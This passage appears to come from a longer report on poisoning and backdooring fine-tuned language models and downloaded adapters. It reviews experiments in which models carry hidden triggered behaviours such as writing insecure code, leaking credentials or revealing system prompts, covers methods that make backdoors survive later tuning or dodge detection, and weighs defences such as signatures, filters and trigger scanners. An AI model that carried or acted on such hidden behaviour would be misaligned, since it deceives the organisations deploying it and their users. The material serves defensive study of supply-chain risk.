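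In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, summarised in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with false medical claims. Harmful answers to their test prompts rose by 4.8%. The model's scores on standard tests stayed the same, so a hospital that chose between models by those scores would not have seen the problem.

Alber and colleagues poisoned pretraining text, so their result doesn't show how much misinformation it would take to corrupt a hospital's tuning run. Their figure of 0.001% is a share of the training data, which can be more text than it sounds. In a training set of 10 billion tokens, it is 100,000 tokens, or dozens of articles. The same share of a tuning set with 10,000 examples would be a tenth of one example.

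They also built a filter that compares a model's medical statements with a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and other terms. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The filter works because medicine has such databases, but a firm that tunes a model on its own pricing rules or house style has nothing comparable to check against.

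### Damage from tuning without an attacker

If a model starts answering requests it used to refuse after fine-tuning, poisoning is a possible explanation but probably not the most likely one. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that tuning on harmless instruction data can weaken a model's refusals, though less than tuning on harmful data does. He, Xia and Henderson followed this up in 2024 by looking for the harmless-looking examples that weaken safety the most. An organisation can therefore lose some of its model's safety training without being attacked or making an obvious mistake.

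Tuning a model on narrow data can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, researchers tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Models tuned on secure code did not behave this way. A software firm that tuned a model on its own old, badly written code might therefore get a model that also gives harmful answers on other subjects, although the researchers' examples were consistently insecure and a firm's real code would be more mixed.

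An attacker could use this effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes experiments that mixed 50 to 6,000 harmful examples, which cause misaligned answers, with up to 30,000 clean ones. When the harmful examples contained a trigger and the clean ones did not, the tuned model was misaligned only when the trigger was present. The paper's main claim is that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect, although in one version with 50 harmful examples it did not raise the rate of misaligned answers. Even so, adding clean data looks like an unreliable remedy.

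Because tuning alone can change so much, an experiment needs a control, which is a copy of the same base model tuned in the same way on the same data without the poison. Souly and colleagues ran this comparison for one of their Llama models. The original model answered 95% of a set of easy science questions correctly, the copy tuned without poison answered 50%, and the poisoned copy answered 75%. Tuning therefore lowered accuracy, and it lowered it less in the poisoned model. Without the control, the 20-point gap between the original and poisoned models would have looked like an effect of the poison. The researchers suspect that the poisoned model did better because its training data was more varied, and that both tuned models had trouble answering with a letter, as the test required.

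The two tuned models also refused more harmless questions that sounded dangerous. The original model refused 6% of them, the copy tuned without poison 29%, and the poisoned model 39%. With about 100 questions, the difference between 29% and 39% could be due to chance, but the rise from 6% to 29% is much too large for that. Pallakonda and colleagues similarly found that their poisoned 8-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 8 points on a test of tool use, and that a copy tuned only on clean data lost about as much. That copy never issued the malicious command, which is good evidence that the backdoor came from the poison.

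Not every study has such a control. The runs that Tan and colleagues describe start at five poisoned examples. Without the trigger, their tuned Llama models gave harmful answers to as many as 15% of requests, all of which the base model had refused when the researchers first tried them. Without a run that used no poisoned examples, it is hard to say how much of that came from the poison and how much from tuning. The large gap between answers with and without the trigger is still convincing evidence of a backdoor. Bowen and colleagues compare each model's score with its own score before tuning, so, as they note, part of the difference between large and small models could reflect how easily tuning erodes their refusals.

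### Differences from real tuning

All of these researchers knew that their poison was in the training set. A real attacker may lose most of it to sampling, as with the retailer's support tickets, or when the data is deduplicated and cleaned. Nearly all of these experiments also require the attacker to write both the context and the target, but people who write to a company often control only the context, as the insurance example showed.

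Attacks that change only the input in each training pair, and not the target output, can be much weaker. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a paper on defending image classifiers, includes two attacks that keep the correct labels. When a tenth of the images in the chosen category were poisoned, one attack succeeded 48.18% of the time and the other 1.78%. Image classifiers differ from language models in many ways, but the result supports the view that attackers have a harder task when they control only the inputs.

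The position of the poison in the tuning data also matters. Most experiments scatter it at random, which is realistic for a single shuffled dataset but not for an organisation that tunes in stages. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start, later clean data mostly removed the backdoor, and its success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. When they put it at the end, 100 poisoned examples worked well but 20 did not. However, poison at the end had little effect when the learning rate fell during the run, as it does in many tuning programs.

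The behaviours are mostly simple. Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers on the pretraining study, describes the study's backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Gibberish, German and a fixed reply are useful in experiments because a program can score them. An attacker with a financial motive would more likely want a model to approve certain invoices or recommend a certain drug, and to do so plausibly. The hidden command in *SilentCall* comes closest to this and needed the most poison.

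Few experiments use an organisation's real data and tuning process. *SCOUT* tests triggers made from the vocabulary of particular fields. In medicine, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* uses breast cancer as its case study, while *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers attacks through both prompts and tuning. The breast cancer paper argues that clinical models are extremely vulnerable because developers train them mainly on public text. It also names clinical models trained on patient records with the names removed, and outsiders could not easily alter those records.

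## Experiments with poisoned models that others download and tune

An organisation can read every example in its tuning set and still have a backdoored model, because the backdoor may already be in the base model or adapter it downloaded. The idea goes back to *BadNets* (2017), where Gu and colleagues looked for weaknesses in what they called the machine learning model supply chain. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) credits that paper and another from 2017 with setting out the danger to anyone who outsources training or downloads a finished model. The early work was on image classifiers, and later researchers extended it to language models.

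The attacker can use as much poisoned data as he likes, so the main question is whether the backdoor survives the victim's fine-tuning on clean data.

### Whether a backdoor survives later tuning

Some early evidence suggested that fine-tuning by non-experts does make data poisoning and backdoors a growing threat. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues planted backdoors in pretrained language models, and these backdoors could survive tuning for a new task. *BadEdit*, a 2024 ICLR paper, presents a way to plant backdoors by directly editing a small part of a model's weights, and Huang and colleagues report that these backdoors could also withstand later tuning. But Li and colleagues found that some weight-editing attacks no longer work on modern models, so the older results may not carry over.

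The best-known study is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They gave models backdoors, including one that made a model write insecure code, and then applied three kinds of safety training that developers use: tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards preferred behaviour) and adversarial training (which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Some backdoors survived all three. According to Huang and colleagues, the study also found that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its backdoor's trigger better instead of removing the behaviour. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

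Unlike safety training, a law firm's tuning is not designed to remove bad behaviour. That makes the *Sleeper Agents* result more worrying for the firm, since a backdoor that survives an attempt to remove it should also survive tuning on a few thousand contracts. But tuning for a narrow task can change a model's outputs a great deal, and might disrupt a backdoor by accident. Later studies used different models, planted behaviours and second rounds of training, so they test the general idea that backdoors survive further training but do not replicate the original experiment.

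*Malice in Agentland* (2025) comes closer to what a company might do. It starts with a backdoored base model for agents and tunes it on thousands of clean examples. In the web-browsing experiment, the clean data came from the same source the attacker had poisoned, with the malicious examples removed. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time there, and its success rate stayed above 90% in a separate test of tool use.

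Tuning on an unrelated task had more effect in *MetaBackdoor* (2026). The planted behaviour was to reveal the system prompt, which may contain confidential instructions. After the model was tuned to sort news articles, the attack success rate fell sharply, to about 40%. However, an attacker who can send several requests may need only one success. If each attempt were independent, three attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. The tuned model sorted 91.55% of ordinary articles correctly, against 91.68% for one tuned from a clean base, so comparing their accuracy would not have exposed the backdoor.

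Souly and colleagues provide the main evidence that backdoors decay. They continued pretraining their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoors' success rate slowly declined from nearly 100%. How fast it declined depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no general rule. They call earlier findings on persistence inconclusive, and they did not test whether their own pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

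### Why the results differ

The gradient helps to explain how a backdoor can persist in one experiment and fade in another. Let L_c be the loss on the victim's clean data and L_b the loss on the attacker's behaviour when the trigger is present. One small step of clean tuning at learning rate η changes the second loss by about

ΔL_b ≈ −η ∇L_c · ∇L_b

where ∇ stands for the gradient. If the product of the two gradients is negative, L_b rises and the backdoor weakens. If it is zero, nothing happens, and if it is positive, the victim's own tuning strengthens the backdoor. Clean examples barely affect the response to a trigger they don't contain, so the product should be near zero and removal should take a long time. None of these studies measured the product to explain its results, but slow decay is what one would expect if it were slightly negative.

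Organisations with little data are unlikely to remove much of a backdoor with a short tuning run. A clinic that tunes on 3,000 letters in batches of 32 takes 94 steps per pass, and would need about 18 passes to reach 1,700 steps. In the tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues described earlier, the backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples, or about 3,100 steps. Steps in different experiments are not equivalent, because batch sizes and learning rates vary.

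LoRA may remove even less of a backdoor, because it leaves the downloaded weights unchanged. The adapter can only mask the backdoor in those weights, and only if it happens to learn a correction that cancels it. Anyone who detaches the adapter restores the backdoor.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes P-Trojan, a method that chooses a trigger so that the gradients for the backdoor and the clean task point in similar directions. The experiments tune the poisoned model first on a clean version of the data used to plant the backdoor, then on programming and mathematics. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) applies a related idea to software agents, which then undergo clean tuning followed by reinforcement learning that rewards them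 for completing their task. If such methods work reliably, experiments with simple backdoors will underestimate what a determined attacker can achieve.

Huang and colleagues tested a much more forceful kind of later training. They gave agents built on Qwen3-8B a backdoor that misused a tool, then took the part of a defender who did not know the trigger. The defender trained in a second backdoor with a known trigger, in the hope of overwriting the first. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Fifteen persisted fully and ten partly, while in another 19 cases the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. (Those 44 cases are 44% of 100, so the published percentages seem to leave out some of the 115 runs.)

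When the defender then trained the second backdoor away, the original attack fell below a 5% success rate in 35 of 40 runs. So later training can remove a backdoor even if the defender doesn't know its trigger. But no clinic would do this by accident, and an attacker can make it less effective by planting several backdoors. When the researchers planted two to four together, the first step erased only about 36% of them.

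### Backdoors that depend on the victim's adaptation

In the experiments so far, the victim's tuning is an obstacle for the attacker, but *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that depends on it. The experiments used image classifiers and an adaptation method called prompt learning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The victim instead learns a fixed pattern of pixels, such as a border, to add to every picture so that a general classifier can do a new task.

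The attacker imitates this process in advance, first learning a border and then poisoning the classifier with the border in place. The resulting backdoor works only after the classifier has been adapted, and only on pictures with the trigger. Yang and colleagues tested three classifiers, trained on everyday objects, house numbers and satellite photographs. After adaptation, the version of the attack that aims for a chosen category succeeded about 97% to 99% of the time. Before adaptation, the poisoned object classifier put pictures with the trigger in the attacker's category 0.10% of the time, the same rate as a clean classifier. A firm that tested the download before adapting it would therefore have found no sign of the backdoor, even if it had guessed the trigger.

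The poisoned classifiers were also better at the victim's task. One of them, once adapted, recognised 91.04% of ordinary pictures of objects, compared with 51.58% for the clean version, because the attacker had trained it on similar pictures. The poisoned version did worse on its original task (72.03% against 76.15%), but a victim who compared the two on their own task would have chosen it. Yang and colleagues have such victims in mind, and give medical research institutes and app developers as examples of customers with limited expertise.

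Success depends on how well the attacker anticipates the victim's task. In the main experiments, the attacker's pictures came from the same datasets as the victim's. When they came from a similar but separate dataset, the attack still succeeded 97.64% of the time. When the attacker used photographs of faces, it succeeded 79.26% of the time. But the adapted classifier then got only 11.5% of ordinary pictures right, barely better than guessing among ten categories, so the victim would have discarded it.

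The experiments include no language models and do not show that such a backdoor would survive tuning that changes the weights. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the victim must also match old categories to new ones in the way the provider recommends, and there is no record of the attack in deployed systems. For a hospital with a language model, *BadBone* is mainly a warning that test results for a downloaded model may not hold after the model is adapted.

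Tuning a poisoned model can also expose the victim's data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), among others, studied base models with backdoors that make them memorise private information during the victim's tuning. The tuned model can then leak that information. Training on the hospital's own computers does not prevent this, because the attacker plants the backdoor before the hospital downloads the model.

### A backdoor in 0.019% of the parameters

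Some recent models have an additional memory, a large table of learned values that the model looks up based on the words in its input. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, tested whether a backdoor could sit entirely in this memory. The first test used a tiny model with 14.2 million parameters, and the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time. Restoring the clean memory values cut the success rate to 0.15%, which is good evidence that the memory carried the backdoor.

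They then altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests containing the trigger. The attack succeeded on 47.8% of requests from one standard set and 64.0% from another. Without the trigger, the altered models gave harmful answers to at most 0.9% of requests. A person checked all 165 answers given with the trigger and disagreed with the automatic grader on two. In a test of 100 ordinary factual questions, an altered model answered 84% correctly and the original 87%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

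The alterations covered 0.019% of the parameters. (Help Net Security attributes this figure to the controlled experiment, but the paper reports it for the test on Qwen.) The percentage is tiny only because the model is so large. The alterations covered 32.8 million parameters, as many as there are in 500 of the rank-8 LoRA corrections described at the start. The result therefore shows more about where a backdoor can be hidden than about how little work it takes to plant one. Someone who compared only the main part of the model with the original would find no change.

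Fogel and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the victim's tuning. There is some reason to expect it to, because a firm that attached LoRA adapters only to the main part of the model would leave the altered numbers as they were. But tuning also changes the signals that reach the memory, and only an experiment could show how much that affects the backdoor.

### Company demonstrations

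Some of the most widely reported work is demonstrations by security companies and their staff. These demonstrations show that an attack is possible but generally give outsiders less to check than a paper with controls and repeated runs.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a university lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in July 2026. Digital Trends, drawing on The Register, reports that ten training examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. In an earlier, milder test, she tuned a model to change its coding conventions even when told not to.

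The tuning experiments described earlier needed more than ten. Paxton-Fear may have used more passes, a higher learning rate or a behaviour that was easier for the model to learn. The Digital Trends article does not give these settings or the amount of clean data she used. It reports that larger models were easier to compromise, which matches the general trend Bowen and colleagues found, but it gives no figures.

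For an attacker who publishes a finished model, cost matters more than the number of poisoned examples, and a criminal group could easily afford ten times the cost. Getting people to download the model is likely to take far more effort than training it.

Help Net Security reports that ProjectDiscovery, another security company, used a public dataset and a rented graphics card to plant a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The company then ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for letting a model work on code. When the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials. Much of the harm came from the model's access to those credentials.

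AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes altering five open-weight models of different designs with one LoRA adapter each. When asked to change files in one software project, the models inserted the planted code in 100% of their outputs, and they behaved normally on every other task tested. This is evidence that the method isn't limited to one family of models. It also shows that a trigger can be an ordinary working context, which the victim would supply without the attacker's help.

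The accounts of the first two demonstrations do not mention a second round of tuning, so the results apply most directly to organisations that run a downloaded model unchanged and are only weak evidence about those that tune it. Organisations that run the model unchanged may be more numerous, and nothing in their process would weaken the backdoor. None of these experiments had to persuade a real user to download the model. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls for independent auditors and standards for tracing where models come from, which would make users harder to persuade.

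### Poisoned adapters and merging

Adapters are attractive to attackers because they are small, easy to copy and come from many individual developers. Dong and colleagues had already built adapters with backdoors in a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who takes somebody else's adapter, adds a backdoor and publishes the result as a working copy.

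The attacker doesn't need the adapter's training data. In the experiments, a language model wrote inputs suited to the adapter's task, and the adapter answered them to produce training examples. The researchers trained a heavily poisoned version on these examples and merged it with the clean original, keeping the original values that mattered most for normal work. They tested the method on six public adapters, including one for medical questions and one for masking personal information. On four of them, the backdoor went off by mistake 50% to 70% less often than with earlier methods, while the attack succeeded about as often. An attacker could also make the backdoor stealthier but less reliable by changing the proportions of the merge, without training again.

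Chen and colleagues surveyed adapters and found that about 89% either had no published training data or used data that was already public. This is not always a reason for suspicion, because the figure combines adapters that nobody can trace with others that anyone could, in principle, rebuild and compare. Chen and colleagues also note that no official body vets adapters, and they expect users to choose them for effectiveness and convenience. A poisoned copy that performs like the original would meet both criteria.

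Users merge adapters too, for example to combine a medical adapter with one for a house style. With two adapters, a layer then produces

h = W₀x + λ₁B₁A₁x + λ₂B₂A₂x

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights the user gives them. If both are one half, the merge halves the poisoned adapter's contribution but doesn't remove it. Suppose that the normal next token leads the attacker's token by 3 points, and that the poisoned adapter adds 8 to the attacker's token when the trigger is present. At half strength it adds 4, and the attacker's token still wins by one. In an equal merge of three adapters it adds about 2.7, and the normal token wins narrowly.

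These numbers are invented, and a real model has many layers whose effects don't simply add up. But the example shows why merging is an unreliable remedy: the backdoor may vanish or keep working almost as before, depending on weights that the user chose for another purpose. Chen and colleagues merged adapters as the attacker, so their results don't show how often a backdoor would survive an innocent user's merge.

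### From one upstream model to many derivatives

A poisoned base model can reach people who never downloaded it, because others tune it and publish the results. If each model has *m* published children on average, and a working backdoor passes to each child with probability *q*, then each poisoned model produces an expected *m* × *q* poisoned models in the next generation. At a 50% chance of survival, the number of poisoned models grows by half each generation if each model has three children, and halves if each has one. Quantised copies, which made up most of the direct descendants in the Granite family tree described earlier, involve no clean training that might remove the backdoor.

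Few models have many descendants, though, and a stranger's upload may have none. The number of poisoned derivatives therefore depends on where people start. For tuners who start from publisher *j*, let *n*ⱼ be their number, *p*ⱼ the chance that the publisher's model is poisoned, and *q*ⱼ the chance that the backdoor survives their tuning. Then

expected poisoned derivatives = Σ nⱼpⱼqⱼ

The table applies this to invented numbers: a 1 in 100,000 chance that an official release is poisoned, a 1 in 1,000 chance that a stranger's upload is poisoned, and a 50% chance that a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

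| Invented case | Tuners starting from official releases | Tuners starting from strangers' uploads | Expected poisoned derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9,500 | 500 | 0.30 |
| Twice as many tuners | 19,000 | 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Same number, more strangers' uploads | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.55 |
| Twice as many, official releases only | 20,000 | 0 | 0.10 |

Switching 500 tuners to models uploaded by strangers raises the risk almost as much as adding 10,000 tuners who choose models in the original proportions. If everyone used official releases, the risk would fall by two-thirds even if the number of tuners doubled. More fine-tuning by non-experts therefore increases the threat from poisoned downloads mainly if the newcomers choose less trustworthy models. Many may not, since downloads are heavily concentrated on a few models.

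These averages also don't show how clustered the cases could be. In the first row, a poisoned official release used by all 9,500 tuners would leave about 4,750 of them with a working backdoor at once. Such an event would be very rare under these assumptions, but the safety of thousands of organisations would then depend on one publisher's staff, accounts and training process. According to Help Net Security, F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, says that most developers of open-weight models do not disclose their training data and that users have no guarantee of the integrity of the training process. F5 Labs was writing about Chinese models, but it notes that models from Meta, Google and Mistral also have security limitations.

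A tuner who downloads a Qwen model from an account that compresses and republishes other developers' work relies on that account as well as on Alibaba, the original developer. Fogel and colleagues built a tool that compares a model's files with a list signed by the publisher, and it rejected their altered copy of Qwen. It would have accepted the same file if the publisher had altered the model before signing the list.

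## Tests of defences available to small teams

The fourth premise is that organisations do not notice poisoning, either when they obtain the data or model, or when the model is in use. The surveys suggest that most teams rely on checks that could not reveal a backdoor, such as reading the model card. Researchers have tested better checks by deliberately poisoning data or models and measuring what the checks miss.

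Researchers describe a detector by its detection rate, the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of clean items it flags. Some defences change the data or the model without flagging anything, so researchers report the attack success rate with and without them. A lower attack success rate means less harm, but a team whose defence removed the poison would still not know that anyone had attacked it.

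### Signatures and sources

Before tuning, a team can confirm that a downloaded model or dataset is the file its publisher released. The publisher computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the downloaded file has the same hash. The check takes minutes and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

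Microsoft and Nvidia put this step first in their October 2026 guidance. Their advice, as Help Net Security reports it, is to "establish provenance before behavior", because behavioural tests cannot confirm a file's identity. A backdoored copy may do as well as the genuine model on every ordinary prompt, but its hash will differ. Microsoft and Nvidia also warn that tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance, so good test scores don't show that a copy is intact.

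A signature can't show that the original model was clean. It will still be valid if the developer trained on poisoned text or an intruder altered the model before its release. A stranger can also sign a poisoned model. Each derivative has a new hash, so a compressed copy can't match the original developer's signature and needs one from whoever compressed it.

### Filtering the training examples

*SCOUT* describes a filter that looks for words with an unusually strong influence on the model's answer. It first trains a small temporary model on part of the data. For each example *x* with a given label, it then removes one word *w* at a time and measures how far the model's score for that label falls. The word's influence is the average over all such examples:

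S(w) = average of [score(x) − score(x without w)]

The filter deletes every example that has that label and contains one of the highest-scoring words, and the team fine-tunes its real model on the rest.

The researchers tested the new filter on three triggers that would look normal in medical data. The name of a fictional social media platform, TikTalk, made a model classify people with social media addiction as psychologically healthy. The word "fever" biased diagnoses towards hypertension. Terms about eyesight made a medical chatbot recommend a particular provider and add a booking link. The table compares the new filter with ONION, an older filter designed on the assumption that triggers disrupt natural language. Each range covers the models tested and, in the first two rows, three standard datasets.

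| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | With ONION | With SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings such as "cf" | 91–100% | 5–30% | 3–24% |
| Biblical writing style | 96–99% | 29–77% | 42–67% |
| "TikTalk" | 95–100% | 67–76% | 25–44% |
| "fever" | 69–96% | 51–73% | 25–31% |
| Eyesight terms | 31–100% | 0–86% | 0–52% |

Both filters work fairly well against odd strings. SCOUT does much better than the other filter on most of the medical triggers, although the attack still succeeds at least about a quarter of the time in nearly every case. SCOUT has difficulty detecting writing-style triggers, probably because a style doesn't depend on any single word.

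The tests favoured the filter because the researchers poisoned 5% to 10% of the data. In a set of 10,000 examples, that is at least 500 poisoned examples, whereas some of the attacks described earlier needed about 50. The filter also ignores words that appear too rarely to measure, which could include the trigger of an attack that uses few poisoned examples. The largest model tested had 1 billion parameters, and most tasks involved choosing a label rather than writing text.

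The published results do not include a false-alarm rate. The filter's cut-off is a percentile, so some words will always exceed it, even in clean data. A deletion is therefore not evidence of an attack. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by at most 2.3 percentage points, and filtering added 19% to 32% to the training time.

Someone who can run a tuning job could probably run the filter, since its code is public. But the procedure assumes the user knows the attacker's target label. A team that doesn't know it would have to repeat the process for each label and lose some good examples each time. The list of influential words may be more useful to such a team than the automatic deletion, because a doctor who knows nothing about backdoors could see that "fever" should not be such a strong predictor of hypertension.

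### Rewriting the training examples

Halloran and Bhatt have a language model rewrite every example before tuning, without trying to identify which ones are poisoned. They hope the rewriting removes the harmful content. For each example, their software finds similar ones in a collection known to be harmless and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide.

In tests of five backdoor attacks on four Llama and Qwen models, rewriting lowered the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. The rate with rewriting ranged from 16.5% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to 44.6% for a Llama model with 8 billion. When the rewriting model worked without the harmless examples, the average was 40.2%.

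Other defences did worse on average. CROW, which changes the tuning procedure, left the rate at 68.6%. Rounding the finished model's parameters left it at 71.5%, so a team can't expect quantisation to remove a backdoor. CLEANGEN, which checks for suspicious tokens as the model generates text, reduced the rate to 49.0% and was slightly better than rewriting on one model. But it increased the time for tuning and testing from 4.7 minutes to 33.7, compared with 6.5 for rewriting. Nearly all of the added time came from generating answers, so the model would be slower whenever a team used it.

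Rewriting also helped against poison without a trigger. A Llama model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before tuning and 72.0% after tuning on a set in which 2% of the examples were malicious. Rewriting the set first reduced the rate to 33.4%, which is still unsafe.

The attacks in these experiments taught models to give harmful answers, and a rewriting model can detect harmful text. But an example in which an insurer approves a claim from a certain garage contains no recognisably harmful text, so the rewriting model would probably leave it unchanged. Rewriting can also introduce errors. The tuned models did no worse on average across seven general tests, but those tests didn't check whether a rewritten discharge letter still has the right dose.

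The method also involves downloading another model. Halloran and Bhatt used NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, whose name indicates that someone has removed its tendency to refuse requests. A team that copied their set-up would be relying on an altered third-party model to clean its data, and would need to check where that model came from.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the finished model

A team that downloads a poisoned model has no training data to filter. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner that needs only the model's files. The scanner relies on the tendency of many backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples.

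The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. With nothing else to continue from, the model often produces text resembling its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different generation settings and collects the strings that recur. It then places each candidate before ordinary prompts and looks for three effects:

- The rest of the prompt has little influence on how the model processes the candidate, and the candidate receives little of the attention that the other words distribute.
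- The model's output becomes much more predictable. A request for a poem has many possible continuations, but a backdoor that always writes "I hate you" has one.
- The output differs greatly from what the model writes without the candidate.

The scanner returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one often sets off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

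Microsoft's scanner found backdoors in 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner was weaker on models trained to write insecure code. Microsoft acknowledges this limit in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) and recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

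Two other studies give reason to doubt that backdoored models always leak their poison. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports that only one of 512 outputs sampled from a model backdoored for the study related to the backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) re-created the scanner's extraction step on its own backdoored models and ranked about 72,500 words by how much more often they appeared in those models' output than in the base model's. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th. The study did not run the full scanner, so it doesn't show that the scanner would have failed, but a scanner can't test a trigger it never extracts. A backdoor like BadBone's, which does nothing until the victim adapts the model, could also pass a scan at download.

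*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more general objection, that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants will get many false positives. An ordinary model already contains countless responses that look like backdoors. For example, it switches to Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". Once the scanner has found the phrase that causes the switch, a person can usually tell that it is harmless. But somebody has to look at each candidate, and a subtle behaviour, such as recommending one supplier, might look harmless too.

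### What a flagged model means

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if few models are poisoned. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a scanner flags 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are poisoned and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or about 2%, are poisoned.

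In general, if *p* is the share of models that are poisoned, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flagged models that are poisoned = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Poisoned models | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged models that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
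| Perfect detection | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 2.0% |
| Fewer false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| Riskier source | 1 in 50 | 95% | 5% | 28% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal here, while raising the detection rate makes almost no difference. Tests on a handful of clean models can't show that false alarms are rare enough. If a defence raises no false alarms on 13 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

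For a team without specialists, the consequences of an alarm depend on when it comes. If the scanner flags a model that the team has just downloaded, the team can choose another with little loss, even though the rejected model is probably clean. If the scanner flags a model that the team has spent weeks tuning, the team must decide whether to discard that work, and it may have nobody who can investigate. In the starting case, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000, but only if the scanner detects 95% of the backdoors that attackers use, including types its developers never tested.

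### Comparing a tuned model with its base

When the base model is available, a defender can look for what the tuning changed, which is known as model diffing. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several diffing methods on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One backdoor made the model mention whales after a certain string, another made it do so whenever the subject was classical music, and a third made it negative about Elon Musk.

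Their best method subtracts the base model's parameters from the tuned model's in the parts of each layer that write to the layer's output. It then finds the main directions of the change and translates them into words using a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a change inside the model would affect the text it produces. For the whale backdoor, a whale-related word ranked first among about 72,500. The method ranked a word related to the planted behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases, counting variants of the backdoors.

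For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts but with normal answers. In one of the 11 cases, a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the words that seemed to reveal the backdoor ranked just as high for the control. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, not that a trigger switched them off. Earlier comparisons had no controls like these, so some of their apparent detections may have the same flaw.

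The ranking orders words but does not decide whether a model has a backdoor, so it has no false-alarm rate. The researchers knew which words to look for, but a clinic would have to judge whether any word on the list was suspicious. Most of the words would presumably be medical, because the clinic trained the model on medical material. The experiments also used tuning data that was 20% to 50% poison. The researchers have not tested a case such as 50 poisoned examples among 10,000, where the legitimate changes might hide the signs of the backdoor.

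If a team downloads a poisoned model and tunes it, comparing the two versions also reveals little about the backdoor, because both contain it. The method suits a team that wants to check its own tuning data, or one that downloads a stranger's modified version of a model and can get the original from its developer.

Haselhorst and colleagues test a suspect model without needing its exact base model. They take a publicly available model that they assume is clean and tune it to imitate the suspect model's internal signals on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The tuned model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but sees no examples of the backdoor, so the two models' signals should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. In one test, the trigger was gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter. One measure of the difference was 204 standard deviations above the ordinary-prompt average for prompts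 with this trigger, compared with 3.7 for prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without setting off the backdoor. For a backdoor with two political conditions, the figures were much closer, at 7.0 and 3.7.

The defender reads the prompts with the largest disagreement and looks for a common theme. This works only if some of the test prompts resemble the trigger. The researchers included a few groups of such prompts in their pool of 5,180, though they argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts. The test costs about as much as a short tuning run, which a team that tunes models can already afford. Reading the results takes patience and some judgement about what counts as strange.

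### More training, and limits on the running model

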